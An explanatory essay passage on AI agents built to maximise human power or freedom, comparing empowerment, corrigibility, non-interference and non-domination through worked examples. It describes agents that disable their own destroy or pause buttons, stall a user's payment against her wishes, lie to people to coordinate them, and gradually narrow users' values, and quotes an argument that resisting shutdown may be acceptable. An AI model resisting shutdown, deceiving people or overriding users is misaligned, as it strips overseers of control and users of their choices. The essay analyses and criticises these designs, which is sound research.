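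A pharmacist might well be as strict as the agent about a real coma pill, but the agent would make the same calculation about anything that adds one option and can end most of the others, such as a hard drug or a vow of enclosure. It provides such an option only to people who will almost certainly never use it, because it counts having the option as a gain in a person's power and using it as a disastrous loss.

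The model includes the probability that she takes the pill but not her reasons for taking it. Heitzig and Potham describe the person whom the agent trusts as sufficiently rational, which implies that taking the pill is a mistake. Someone who has thought about it for years and firmly intends to take the pill is the most likely to do so, so the agent has the strongest reason to withhold it from her. London and Heidari's conditions for paternalism, by contrast, depend on whether she lacks relevant information.

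Withholding the pill doesn't override her decision if she can get one elsewhere. In the model, the agent can also take back a pill she already has, which comes much closer to blocking her decision.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Orders to stop are a special case, because they also affect what the agent can do for people later. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person can reach y goals with the agent's help and x goals without it. The agent can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Using a button counts as a possible goal, so each working button adds one to the number she can reach. The agent assumes that at each step she will want it paused with probability p and will destroy it with probability q, if the buttons allow it.

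Suppose she can reach 100 goals with help and 90 without, and the agent's discount factor is 0.99. The agent leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1 in 11, but disables the destroy button unless q is very small. A working button is worth only one goal, while pausing the agent puts ten goals out of her reach temporarily and destroying it does so permanently. In their 2025 calculation, Heitzig and Potham set p at 1 in 100 and q at 1 in 1,000. With those values, the agent would enable both buttons only if the person could reach at least 92 goals without it.

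Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of these numbers the agent accepts being paused but prevents its own destruction. Their proof relies partly on approximations and numerical simulation. It also leaves open how an agent behaves when people depend on it heavily. With the same settings for inequality as before, their equations imply that the agent leaves the pause button working only if

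p < (x + 1) / (γy(y − x))

where γ is now the agent's discount factor. If the agent doubles the number of goals she can reach, from 50 to 100, it accepts pauses in at most about 1 step in 100. If it raises the number from 10 to 100, the limit is about 1 in 800. The 2025 supplement gives a more comforting figure. With y at 100 and both p and q at 1 in 100, it reports that the agent disables both buttons only if she could reach no more than about one goal without it, whereas the condition above, from the 2026 equations, puts that limit at about 49. The more people rely on such an agent, the less it lets them pause it.

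Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the agent may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They write that "it is not clear whether" such effects "should be considered undesirable or not", because they occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. This argument has some merit. A patient whose breathing depends on a machine may be glad that it didn't stop when she pressed the wrong button, and one angry user shouldn't necessarily be able to destroy a system that thousands of others need.

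But in the model, the agent's help always increases what the person can do, whereas people want a destroy button mainly because an agent might turn out to be harmful. In practice the agent would have to estimate x and y itself, and a faulty agent may well overestimate how useful it is. The defence is also circular, because it relies on the agent disabling the button only when this scores well on the objective, and critics cite the disabled button as evidence that the objective measures the wrong thing.

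Heitzig and Potham warn that their measure will almost certainly miss important aspects of power, and that a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could lead to wishful thinking. Because of the gaps in the measure, they want the agent to favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest. These gaps are also a good reason to leave the destroy button working. Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the agent plan as if it might one day start to act at random or to minimise human power. This should make the destroy button more valuable to it, but they don't recalculate the button model on that assumption.

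### Accepting correction

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goals and shut it down. Heitzig and Potham want corrigibility to emerge from the pursuit of human power. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, instead make it the agent's only objective. Their agent aims to keep certain people, its principals, able to understand, guide and correct it. It does not resist shutdown or changes to its goals, however useful it expects to be.

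*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* is a proposal with a research plan and reports no experiments. It includes dozens of short stories for training a language model, each labelled as corrigible behaviour or not. In one story labelled corrigible, the principal orders the agent to shut down. The agent does so without protest, although it knows that someone may destroy or alter it while it is off. In another, also labelled corrigible, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns once that killing him is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead, but obeys when the principal insists. An agent protecting future options might instead stall indefinitely.

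A story about drinking is closer to the coma pill case. The principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes the principal less able to correct the agent that night and more likely to fall ill later. The agent considers secretly giving the principal a drug that removes the desire to drink. It expects the drug to work and the principal to approve later, but decides against the plan because drugging someone might move power from the principal to the agent. Instead, it advises the principal to stop drinking and offers the drug openly. The principal refuses, and the agent accepts the refusal. Goal-based power has no term for power that moves to the agent, so an agent maximising it would not have this reason to hold back.

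The label on that story indicates how a model should act, but the objective doesn't clearly require it to act that way. A sober principal can correct the agent better than a drunk one, so an agent that maximised the principal's ability to correct it would still have a reason to use the drug. Its caution about manipulation stops it. Even with this caution, an agent pursuing the objective can be intrusive. In another story, the agent keeps half-following a stressed principal around so that the principal can notice its flaws, and stops only after the principal explains that rest is important for correcting it well. Potham and Harms label this as corrigible too.

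Deference also gives little protection to anyone except the principal, as the burglar example shows. Potham and Harms want to address this through certification of principals, legal liability, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. A system with such limits would no longer obey every order. The agent in their stories also makes an exception when several people share the role of principal, refusing to stop listening to one of them unless all agree.

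Designers may be able to combine helpfulness and corrigibility instead of choosing one as the single objective. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goals without giving up any reward. At each step, it takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the prediction already assumes that its goals stay the same, the agent gains nothing by preventing a change. Hudson shows that these goals also give the agent a reason to let people override it mid-action. Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds and on language models that received it through a prompt.

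Such a method, applied to goal-based power, could remove the agent's reason to disable its pause button. That would be safer than relying on p, x and y having the right values, because the agent would accept a pause even when it expected the pause to do people great harm. But an agent that accepts correction may not carry out every order. A corrigible assistant could still stall the payment to the restaurant, because the payment doesn't change the assistant itself. The woman could then override it or switch it off and make the payment herself, unless only the assistant has access to her account.

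## What an agent that must not interfere may do

A capability-maximising assistant may stall the woman's payment to her friend's restaurant. Designers could instead forbid it to obstruct her, and philosophers offer two standards for such a rule. *Non-interference* forbids the agent to obstruct what people might do, while *non-domination* forbids it even to have an unchecked ability to obstruct them. An agent that did nothing and could do nothing would meet both standards.

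### Never interfering and minimising interference

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished a rule against doing something from a goal of reducing how often it happens. He called the rule a *side constraint* because it limits how an agent may pursue its goals and is not itself a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B, an innocent person. If A's goal is to minimise killings, he should kill B, but a side constraint against killing forbids this even though three people will die instead of one.

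In a milder version, an AI agent runs the locks in a block of flats. A man there plans to barricade two neighbours in their homes for the day, using planks that an unsuspecting woman upstairs has promised to bring him. If nothing milder would work in time, an agent that minimises interference would lock the woman in, because then one person is stuck instead of two. An agent under a side constraint may warn the neighbours or tell the woman what the planks are for, but it may not lock her in. It might be allowed to lock the man in, since Nozick's constraints concern unprovoked force.

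Telling the agent to minimise only its own interference doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the law requires the agent to stop payments from anyone who becomes insolvent, and the agent expects a woman to become insolvent if she invests in her friend's restaurant. It would block the investment, because that is one interference today, while allowing it would mean blocking several payments next year. If the goal covers everybody's interference, the agent would also have a reason to persuade people to live alone, because people who rarely meet interfere with each other less.

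Nozick based side constraints on the fact that people are separate. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because she gets the benefit herself. If an agent harms one person to spare another, the person it harms gets nothing in return. This argument works well for the woman with the planks, but not for the frozen bank account, where the same person loses this year and gains next year. Nozick saw that a ban on sacrificing one person for another doesn't by itself rule out paternalism. To do that, rights must protect people's choices even when they leave those people worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his book contains suggestive material for this step but no compelling case.

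The strength of a constraint also depends on whether the agent may break it and then compensate the person. In one chapter, Nozick treats rights as claims to compensation, so others may cross a person's boundaries without her consent if they leave her no worse off. Under that rule, the woman would have no complaint if freezing her account improved her finances overall, even though she had wanted to own part of her friend's restaurant. Later in the book, Nozick again requires consent, which would protect her.

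*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of people may be a strong reason not to use one person to help others, but that doesn't show that no benefit could ever justify it. Nozick left open an exception for preventing a moral catastrophe. Designers may want a similar exception for an agent, but if the agent decides what counts as a catastrophe, its constraint is much weaker than it appears.

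### What counts as interference

An agent can't follow either instruction until somebody defines interference. On the narrowest definition, only physical prevention reduces a person's freedom. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, attributes this view to Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines interference more broadly, saying that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

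Suppose the assistant tells the woman that it will lock her out of her email if she invests. It has interfered under Pettit's definition. Under the narrow definition, she is still free to invest, but Carter's version also counts combinations of actions, and she can no longer both invest and keep her email.

Property makes interference even harder to define. Berlin doubted that poverty alone makes people unfree, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen and others have replied that the shopkeeper or the police will stop a man who tries to leave a shop with a jacket he can't afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that lack of money is a good guide to what other people will stop someone from doing. On this view, an AI agent that runs a ticket barrier interferes with every passenger who has no ticket. An agent that must never interfere couldn't run the barrier, guard a warehouse or keep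 a thief out of the woman's account. To let it do these things, designers have to define interference as obstructing what people are entitled to do, and then tell the agent what those entitlements are.

Philosophers also disagree about which obstacles make people unfree. Some count an obstacle only if whoever created it is morally responsible for it. If an AI agent can't be morally responsible for anything, then on this view a door it decides to lock doesn't make people unfree, just as a door blocked by a snowdrift doesn't, unless the agent's makers or owners are responsible. Others require only that a person's action caused the obstacle. That makes it easier to attribute the locked door to the makers, since putting the agent in charge of the locks helped cause the door to be locked.

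### The baseline problem

Whether an agent has interfered with someone depends on the baseline, the situation we compare with the present one. Suppose an assistant has read a blind man's letters to him every morning for two years, and one day it switches itself off. He can do less than he could last week. But before he had the assistant, a volunteer read to him on Fridays, and if she still comes, he can do as much as if he had never had it.

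The same two baselines lead to the opposite conclusions when an agent uses a scarce resource. Suppose the assistant has reserved the library's only scanner for him every Tuesday for a year. Other readers can do as much as they could last week, but less than they could if the assistant didn't exist.

| What the assistant does | Compared with last week | Compared with a world without the assistant |
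|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off while the volunteer still comes | Interferes | Does not interfere |
| Switches itself off after the volunteer scheme has closed because everyone had an assistant | Interferes | Interferes |
| Declines a task it has never done | Does not interfere | Does not interfere |
| Keeps the scanner on Tuesdays | Does not interfere | Interferes |

With last week as the baseline, an agent must continue any help it starts giving, so a cautious agent would avoid starting anything it might have to stop. This baseline also lets the agent keep whatever it has taken, because last week's loss becomes part of this week's baseline.

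A world without the assistant is a better baseline in both respects, but it lets the agent abandon people who have come to depend on the agent, as long as their earlier alternatives still exist. This baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time, since after two years nobody knows whether the man would have learned braille or moved in with his brother without the assistant.

Pettit mentions a third possibility, from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that to interfere with someone is to invade her body or property, or to leave her with worse choices than she is entitled to. If the man's contract promises thirty days' notice, switching off is interference only if it happens without that notice. This gives people a rule they can look up, but the company that writes the contract then largely decides what its assistant may do to them.

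### Leaving someone helpless

Suppose a woman who lives alone falls in her kitchen and can't get up. Her neighbour's AI assistant hears her through the wall and does nothing. The assistant has met the standard of non-interference because it hasn't obstructed her. A capability theorist can object that a standard of freedom that permits this misses most of what makes freedom valuable, because the woman can do almost nothing she has reason to value.

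Defenders of negative liberty can answer that the assistant acted wrongly without making her less free. People owe each other honesty, gratitude and help, and calling all of these freedom would make them harder to tell apart. Nozick went further and denied that people have any general right to help. He thought such rights must come from a special interaction, most often a contract. On this view, the woman's own assistant would usually owe her help, because somebody sold it to her for that purpose. Her neighbour's assistant would not, so designers who want it to call an ambulance have to add a duty of rescue.

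Keeping that duty separate from freedom matters in practice. If obstructing people and failing to help them both reduce the same total, an agent may obstruct one person whenever this lets it help another more. If its duty to help never permits interference, the agent may call an ambulance for the woman but may not divert one already on its way to somebody else.

Philosophers who equate freedom with ability think that the distinction between being unfree and being unable has no principled basis, and that it may make natural misfortunes seem less important than social ones. One reason to keep the distinction, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people may object to restrictions on things they couldn't have done anyway. A man who can't climb stairs has a complaint if an assistant bars him from the upper floor. An agent that tracked only empowerment would miss this complaint,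 because the man can still do everything he could do before.

Capability theorists also have more trouble avoiding paternalism than defenders of negative liberty do, because an agent that secures valued capabilities must favour some options over others. Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that the approach would lose every trace of paternalism only if it also valued freedom independently of its content. These arguments support keeping non-interference as one standard for an agent, but it isn't sufficient, because an agent could meet it and still leave the woman on the floor.

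### Power that the agent never uses

An agent that could stop people at any time but never does also meets the standard of non-interference. Pettit thinks this shows that non-interference is the wrong account of freedom. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and takes slavery as its model of unfreedom. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. Domination means being subject to another's unchecked ability to interfere, even if it is never used. Pettit's modern example is a worker whose employer could fire her for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, which he writes gives her latitude but not liberty.

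Only some powers of this kind make someone unfree as a person. Pettit is concerned with *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs or moving house. People are secure enough in these when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. An assistant dominates the woman if it could empty her account at will and nothing checks it, but not if it could only play the wrong song.

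Republicans can accept some interference. The software that a woman installs to stop herself sending drunken messages interferes with her under her own control, as long as she can remove it when she is sober. The company that supplies it may be more of a problem, because on Pettit's account a group can dominate people. A company that can rewrite its assistant overnight may therefore dominate its users even if the assistant follows strict rules.

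Kolodny would replace the concept of domination with *subordination*, a relation of inferiority that holds only between individual human beings. On his account, an AI system with power over everybody would not subordinate anyone unless some people ranked above the rest by controlling it. Domination is more useful for judging AI agents because it doesn't require the powerful party to be human.

Carter and Kramer reply that negative liberty already covers the slave's case if we measure it properly. A slave who must flatter his master to be left alone can't both go to market and keep his self-respect, so he has lost a combination of actions. He also runs a higher risk of interference than a free person. Jafarov and Huseynli (2022) explain in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability* that, on this view, people are free to do something in proportion to the probability that nobody will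 interfere. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that this makes interference with the slave a matter of likelihood and contingent fact. Quentin Skinner, a leading republican, rejects this and holds that the master's power removes the slave's liberty, however unlikely the master is to use it.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that even if the two views always agreed about who is free, their agreement could have two explanations. Domination might be just a kind of negative unfreedom, or the two might be distinct but tend to occur together. They do tend to occur together when the master is human, because nobody can guarantee a master's kindness. With AI agents, domination could occur with little negative unfreedom if engineers learned to build an agent with enormous power and almost no chance of misusing it.

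One difficulty for Skinner's position is that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, everybody would be unfree, since any passer-by could stab us. Republicans have answered that freedom requires only that others be unable to interfere *with impunity*, but this is hard to apply to an agent that no court can punish. Ingham and Lovett, two other republicans, propose instead that if nobody would behave differently on learning that someone wouldn't interfere, we may ignore the possibility that he would.

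To apply this test to an assistant, suppose everyone learned for certain that it would never misuse its access to their money. If people would then close the second bank accounts they keep as a precaution, the possibility of misuse affects how they live now, so the assistant dominates them. The assistant doesn't dominate them if they would change nothing.

Jafarov and Huseynli argue that this does not make probability irrelevant, because people ignore a danger that is unlikely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a husband who could keep his wife at home, but she is terminally ill, deeply depressed and has no wish to leave. Nobody would behave differently if they learned that he would never stop her, yet his power over her is still unchecked.

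### An agent that doubles everyone's options

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent raises the number of options each person has from 100 to 200 but keeps the ability to take all 200 away. If the chance that it takes them away in a given year is *p*, each person's expected number of options that year is 200(1 − *p*). On the probability view, people are freer with the agent than without it if *p* is below 50%.

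The limit is much stricter for long plans. Suppose the agent also doubles the number of fifty-year plans open to people from 100 to 200, and that each succeeds only if the agent leaves people alone throughout. If the risk of interference is 1% a year, the agent leaves them alone for all fifty years about 61% of the time, so the 200 plans are equivalent to 121 secure ones. If the risk is above about 1.4% a year, they are equivalent to fewer than 100, and the agent has made people less free over a lifetime.

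On Pettit's view, people in this example have more latitude but depend on the agent's goodwill for all 200 options, including the 100 they had before. Lowering *p* doesn't change that, but giving up the power would. For example, an agent can open a door every time the woman asks, or it can give her the key. If the agent is certain to open the door without delay, both arrangements give her the same empowerment and goal-based power, but only the key ends her dependence on the agent.

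Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an agent pursuing human power may gain more power than it gives. For example, it might do scientific research and share results, some of which only it can understand. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem if humans gain power too. On the republican view of freedom, it is a problem if the agent's advantage lets it interfere with people unchecked, even if everyone can do more than before.

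Some risk seems acceptable, as the probability view holds, because almost any agent that can help people with their money can also obstruct them. But applying this view requires an estimate of *p*, and good behaviour is weak evidence that *p* is low. An agent with a 5% yearly chance of taking everything away would still have about a 77% chance of going five years without doing so, and a software update could suddenly change the odds. As long as nobody can measure such risks well, both views support similar precautions, such as letting people hold their own keys, keeping a working off switch and having another provider available.

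### A floor under human power

One compromise is to let an agent pursue an ordinary goal, such as running a household cheaply, as long as it doesn't reduce what people can do. The idea grew out of *impact measures*, which reduce an agent's reward when its actions depart too far from a baseline. Relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) is based on which states can still be reached, and attainable utility preservation (Turner and colleagues, 2020) on how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

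As Heitzig and Potham point out, both measure what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's perspective, not what humans can do. Suppose a robot locks the garden gate with a code that only it knows. The family can no longer get into the garden, but the robot still can, so it has lost nothing. If it gave the family its only key, it would lose access, and the measure could penalise it for helping them. A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, but not a constraint.

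Heitzig and Potham suggest using their measure of long-term human power as a constraint instead. They mention two versions without analysing either: human power must never decrease, or it must never fall below its starting level. Suppose a person starts with 5 bits of power, and an agent raises this to 8 by lending her a car. The agent may later take the car back under the second version, but not under the first.

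Either version would protect the blind man better than non-interference does, because the agent couldn't abandon him if that took his power below the floor. The agent would also have no reason to keep adding options forever. But Heitzig and Potham warn that it may be impossible to satisfy such a constraint. People lose power as they age, for example, whatever an agent does.

The restaurant case shows another difficulty. If the assistant paid, the woman could afford ten projects this year and four next year. If it froze her account, she could afford nine this year and ten next year. If it persuaded her to invest less, she could afford ten this year and six next year.

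- If the floor is ten projects in each year, all three responses break it. Freezing breaks it this year, and the other two break it next year.
- If the floor is 15 projects over both years, making the payment breaks it, so the assistant must freeze her account or persuade her to invest less.

A floor applies to how much power a person has, whatever the cause, so the agent must override her when her own decisions would take her below it. To turn the floor into a side constraint in Nozick's sense, designers would have to count only the losses that the agent causes, which requires a baseline to measure them against. The assistant does cause her loss when it makes the payment she ordered, so the designers would also have to exempt losses she chooses for herself. The constraint would then protect her decision about the restaurant, but by respecting her choice rather than preserving her power.

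### Five cases under four standards

The table compares empowerment with non-interference, non-domination and thresholds of valued capabilities. The thresholds column combines Nussbaum's demand that everyone reach certain minimums with London and Heidari's condition that nobody lose a life plan she values. In the delay case, only the assistant can make the payment. In the dangerous tool case, the woman wants to borrow a power saw that belongs to a tool library.

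| What the agent does | Empowerment | Thresholds | Non-interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens her cellar unasked, after she has lost the key | Should | May | May | May, if she controls its access to her locks |
| Declines to help her with a new task | Should not, if helping would add options | Should not, if she needs the help to reach a minimum | May | May, if she can find help elsewhere |
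| Delays her irreversible payment past the deadline | Should, if waiting keeps enough options open | Should not, if the investment is part of a life plan she values | Should not | Should not, unless she set the delay and can cancel it |
| Refuses to lend her the saw | Should, if she is likely enough to injure herself | May, unless she needs it to reach a minimum | May | May, under a rule she can challenge |
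| Disables its own off switch | Should, if people gain enough from its help | Should not, if she values living without it | Should not | Should not |

Only empowerment gives the agent a reason to open the cellar, because access to another room raises her score even if she doesn't want to use it. Non-domination also puts a condition on the agent's access to all her locks, because an agent that can open them at will can probably close them too.

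When the agent declines to help a person, any option she misses counts as a loss under empowerment, while only serious shortfalls count under thresholds. Neither counts under non-interference, because she can still do everything she could do before she asked. Under non-domination, whether the refusal is a problem depends on whether she can get help elsewhere, since an agent that is her only source of help can set whatever terms it likes.

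Maximising her empowerment favours delaying the payment, because she keeps her other options while she waits. Thresholds protect the payment because of its place in her plans, and non-interference protects it because the money is hers. Non-domination permits a cooling-off period that she controls but not one that the agent can extend at will.

Whether the saw increases her empowerment depends on how likely she is to injure herself. Under non-interference, what the agent may do depends on who owns the saw, so it could refuse to lend her the library's but could not withhold her own. Under thresholds, the agent would have to lend her the saw if, for example, she couldn't heat her house without cutting wood. Non-domination requires a rule that limits the agent's discretion, even if its refusal is sensible.

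An agent can raise people's empowerment by disabling its off switch, because people lose its help when they turn it off. Thresholds count against disabling the switch when living without the agent is one of the plans a person values. Non-interference counts against it because it removes an option the person had. Under non-domination, the switch matters even if nobody ever wants to use it, because it helps keep the agent's power in check.

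## Advice, persuasion and dependence

Steering, one of the six responses to the restaurant investment, changes what a person believes or wants, while a locked door or a frozen account changes what she can do. A rule against interference prohibits lies if misrepresentation counts as interference, as it does for Pettit, but it still allows an assistant to select true statements for their effect on her.

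### Wanting less

Berlin described a man with a wounded leg who can end the pain by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg and training himself to want nothing that requires the leg. He argued that a tyrant could similarly condition his subjects to want the life he had planned for them. Like a contented slave, they would have everything they wanted without being free. Sen worried about a slower process that needs no tyrant, in which people who have been deprived for years often come to want only what they can get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Asking people with these preferences whether they are satisfied can make a hard life look acceptable.

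Goal-based power avoids both problems because it counts every goal a person might have, including those she doesn't hold now. Suppose a woman is certain to succeed if she decides to keep house, but has only a 10% chance of becoming a nurse if she tries. She grew up assuming that nursing was impossible and now says she doesn't want it. An assistant that measured satisfied wants would find nothing to improve. Her goal-based power is log₂(1² + 0.1²), or about 0.01 bits. If a college opened nearby and raised her chance to 90%, her power would rise to 0.86 bits, so an assistant that maximised her power would have a reason to help open one. Persuading her that she is happy at home would not raise her power.

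The agent also loses nothing if somebody else persuades her. Suppose the college is open, but her relatives have convinced her that women like her don't become nurses. Her score stays at 0.86 bits, because it measures how likely she would be to succeed if she tried. The score therefore doesn't reflect her loss of practical reason, which is on Nussbaum's list. It would also be the same if she had seriously considered nursing and decided against it.

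Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the agent gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they probably have. That would make the assistant more useful, but it could bring back Berlin's problem. Suppose the woman in the example is equally likely to want either life. Weighting her squared chance of each life by the probability that she wants it gives a score of 0.505. Opening the college raises the score to 0.905. If the agent scores the future by the goals she will have then, persuading her to give up nursing, so that the probability she wants it falls to 1%, raises the score to 0.990, which is higher than the score for opening the college.

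### How an agent that ignores wants can still shape minds

Even an agent that gives every goal equal weight has reasons to influence what people think. It estimates their power with a model of how they act on a given goal, so changing their beliefs or skills changes the estimate. Some of this influence would be welcome. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham note that if people choose better in some situations than in others, the agent has a reason to bring those situations about. They also expect it to teach useful skills and share information, though they call this an intuition.

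The agent would also decide how many options to show someone. An agent that maximised empowerment would show as many as possible, but the longer the list, the more likely they are to pick the wrong option. Heitzig and Potham model this. The table applies their model to a woman whose chance of picking the option she wants from a list of *k* is 20/(19 + *k*).

| Options on the list | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her goal-based power |
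|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits |

The agent would show her 19 options, even though she would then pick the wrong one nearly half the time. In this model, she always makes about that many errors with the best list, unless she is a very poor chooser or the designers give more weight to reliability by raising each score to an exponent above 2 instead of squaring it. Many people would rather have five options and usually get what they want. The model also assumes that she can't choose an option that isn't on the list, so the agent removes an option by leaving it off. An assistant that doesn't mention an option only steers her away from it, but she may never learn that it exists.

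Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might give people false beliefs about each other where accurate ones would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They offer no formal analysis, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose thirty people live behind a flood wall, and ten of them have to work through a storm to save it. Each would go if she thought she was needed, but each stays at home because she knows her neighbours are conscientious. The agent tells everyone that only nine others are coming. Nearly all of them go, and the wall holds. They keep their houses and lose no options, but about twenty people go out in the storm unnecessarily because the agent lied.

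As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the agent for the divergence between what people believe about each other and what the agent's own model predicts. They don't spell out a formula, but a standard one is

D = Σ b(a) log₂ [ b(a) / m(a) ]

where b(a) is the probability that people give to an action *a* and m(a) is the probability in the agent's model. If people believe that each neighbour has a 30% chance of coming, and the model says 90%, D is about 1.5 bits. It is zero if the two agree, so the penalty also gives the agent a reason to tell people what its model predicts.

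The penalty discourages lying but does not forbid it, so the agent will still lie if the gain in power is large enough. It also compares people's beliefs with the agent's model, not with the truth, so an agent with a bad model would be rewarded for spreading its mistakes. The penalty covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so the agent could exaggerate how often restaurants fail, or how useful the agent itself is, without being penalised.

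Some false statements come true because people believe them. Suppose two farmers would each clear a shared ditch if they expected the other to turn up, but neither expects it. If the agent tells each that the other is coming, both come, and what they were told turns out to be true. Heitzig and Potham recognise the related difficulty that an agent's predictions sometimes influence the events it predicts.

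### Serving people's intentions

An assistant that tries to do what people want can also influence them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such an assistant may wear down people's control over their lives even if it is truthful and seeks no power for itself. The assistant looks for actions that people will approve of, but its actions can change what people want, and therefore what they approve of. Someone with a few predictable wants is easier to please than someone with many, so making people's wants fewer and more predictable may be the easiest way to win their approval.

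People may not notice when an AI agent influences their choices, in which case they won't discourage the influence by disapproving of it. Mitelut and colleagues distinguish feeling in control from being in control, and cite psychological research in which people misjudge whether they caused an event.

Small simulations illustrate the argument. In one, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, the second gives 4 a quarter of the time, the third gives 10 a tenth of the time, and the fourth gives 100 a hundredth of the time. All four give the same reward on average. A learning program observes the results and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It should rate them equally, but over ten runs of 10,000 steps it ranked the first action best 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%, because its estimates jumped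 after a win and sank during a losing streak.

In another simulation, the value a person places on each of four actions drifts at random, and she keeps using all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that recommends the action she values most and slightly raises its value each time. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet she ends up choosing one action almost exclusively. An AI system that knows only her original values slows this narrowing but doesn't stop it.

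Such a small nudge matters because it always points the same way. If the value moves one unit up or down at random 10,000 times, it typically ends about 100 units from where it started, since most of the moves cancel out. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit on each move adds 50 units over the same period. The person also earned more reward with the AI system than without it, so the system had helped her, if helping means satisfying her wants.

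All four actions remained available, so her empowerment didn't fall. Her effective empowerment fell because her choices became predictable, but it would have fallen by the same amount if she had settled on one action by herself. None of the measures in this literature distinguishes a decision that a person reached by herself from one that an assistant led her to.

The simulations support a narrower claim than the argument makes. They show how influence could accumulate by accident, but not that assistants will discover manipulation as a strategy. The simulated system recommends what the user already likes best, without planning to simplify her values, and Mitelut and colleagues built in the effect of its recommendations on those values. An assistant has a reason to change what a user will want next year if it gains from her approval over many years, but not if it gains only from approval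 of its current answer.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should maximise approval plus a separate term for agency. This term is the sum of the values of the goals open to each person, with any value that has shrunk multiplied by a penalty factor ζ. They say this allows for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency, but that result is hard to get from the formula. Suppose a goal is worth 10 and ζ is 0.5. If the goal's value shrinks to 9, it counts as 4.5, and if the goal disappears, it counts as 0. The agent can therefore lose at most 10, which enough approval would outweigh. If designers instead made ζ negative, say −100, a goal that shrank to 9 would count as −900, but one that disappeared would still count as 0, so the agent would score higher by destroying a goal than by damaging it.

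The proposal also relies heavily on the AI system's judgement. It counts only goals that promote well-being, and Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to increasingly assess the effects on agency, because people can't do so reliably. They suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical start. They come very close to what Berlin feared when they consider it feasible that safe AI systems which selected people's goals for them would promote well-being better than systems that pursued the goals people intend.

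### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the book *Nudge*, defends what he calls choice engines, AI systems that steer people openly and leave them free to refuse. A choice engine might know that someone eats sensibly all day and snacks at ten in the evening, and rearrange a menu at that hour without removing anything. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a 2026 reply, sets out his reasoning before attacking it. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek opposed steering partly because people know their own circumstances better than officials do. In his reasoning, that objection weakens if an AI system knows more than a person about her options, her biases and what she will regret, and she keeps her freedom of choice if she can always choose otherwise.

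Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism and calls for regulation because designers may be self-interested and AI systems may be biased or manipulative. The Cosmos Institute objects even to an engine without these faults. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, much as they develop muscles. Someone who lets an engine choose her car may get a better car and lose nothing that matters. If she lets it make every important choice for ten years, she can still opt out, but she may no longer know when she should. She would also be less likely to notice if the engine's owner began to exploit her.

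Another objection concerns what counts as a bias, since the engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. The woman who invests in her friend's restaurant may be overoptimistic, or she may value the friendship more than the money. If the engine treats her loyalty as a bias, it replaces her standard with its own, and she may feel that she has become more rational. Her later choices then reflect the engine's earlier advice, so its predictions of them become more accurate.

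The Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This is good evidence that help can prevent people from learning a skill, but weaker evidence about judgement in general, because deciding what to value differs from answering exam questions. People have also long relied on doctors and accountants without losing the ability to run their lives, and someone who doesn't have to compare insurance policies has more time to think about whether to change careers. Neither side has much evidence on how much judging a person can hand over before losing the ability to do it.

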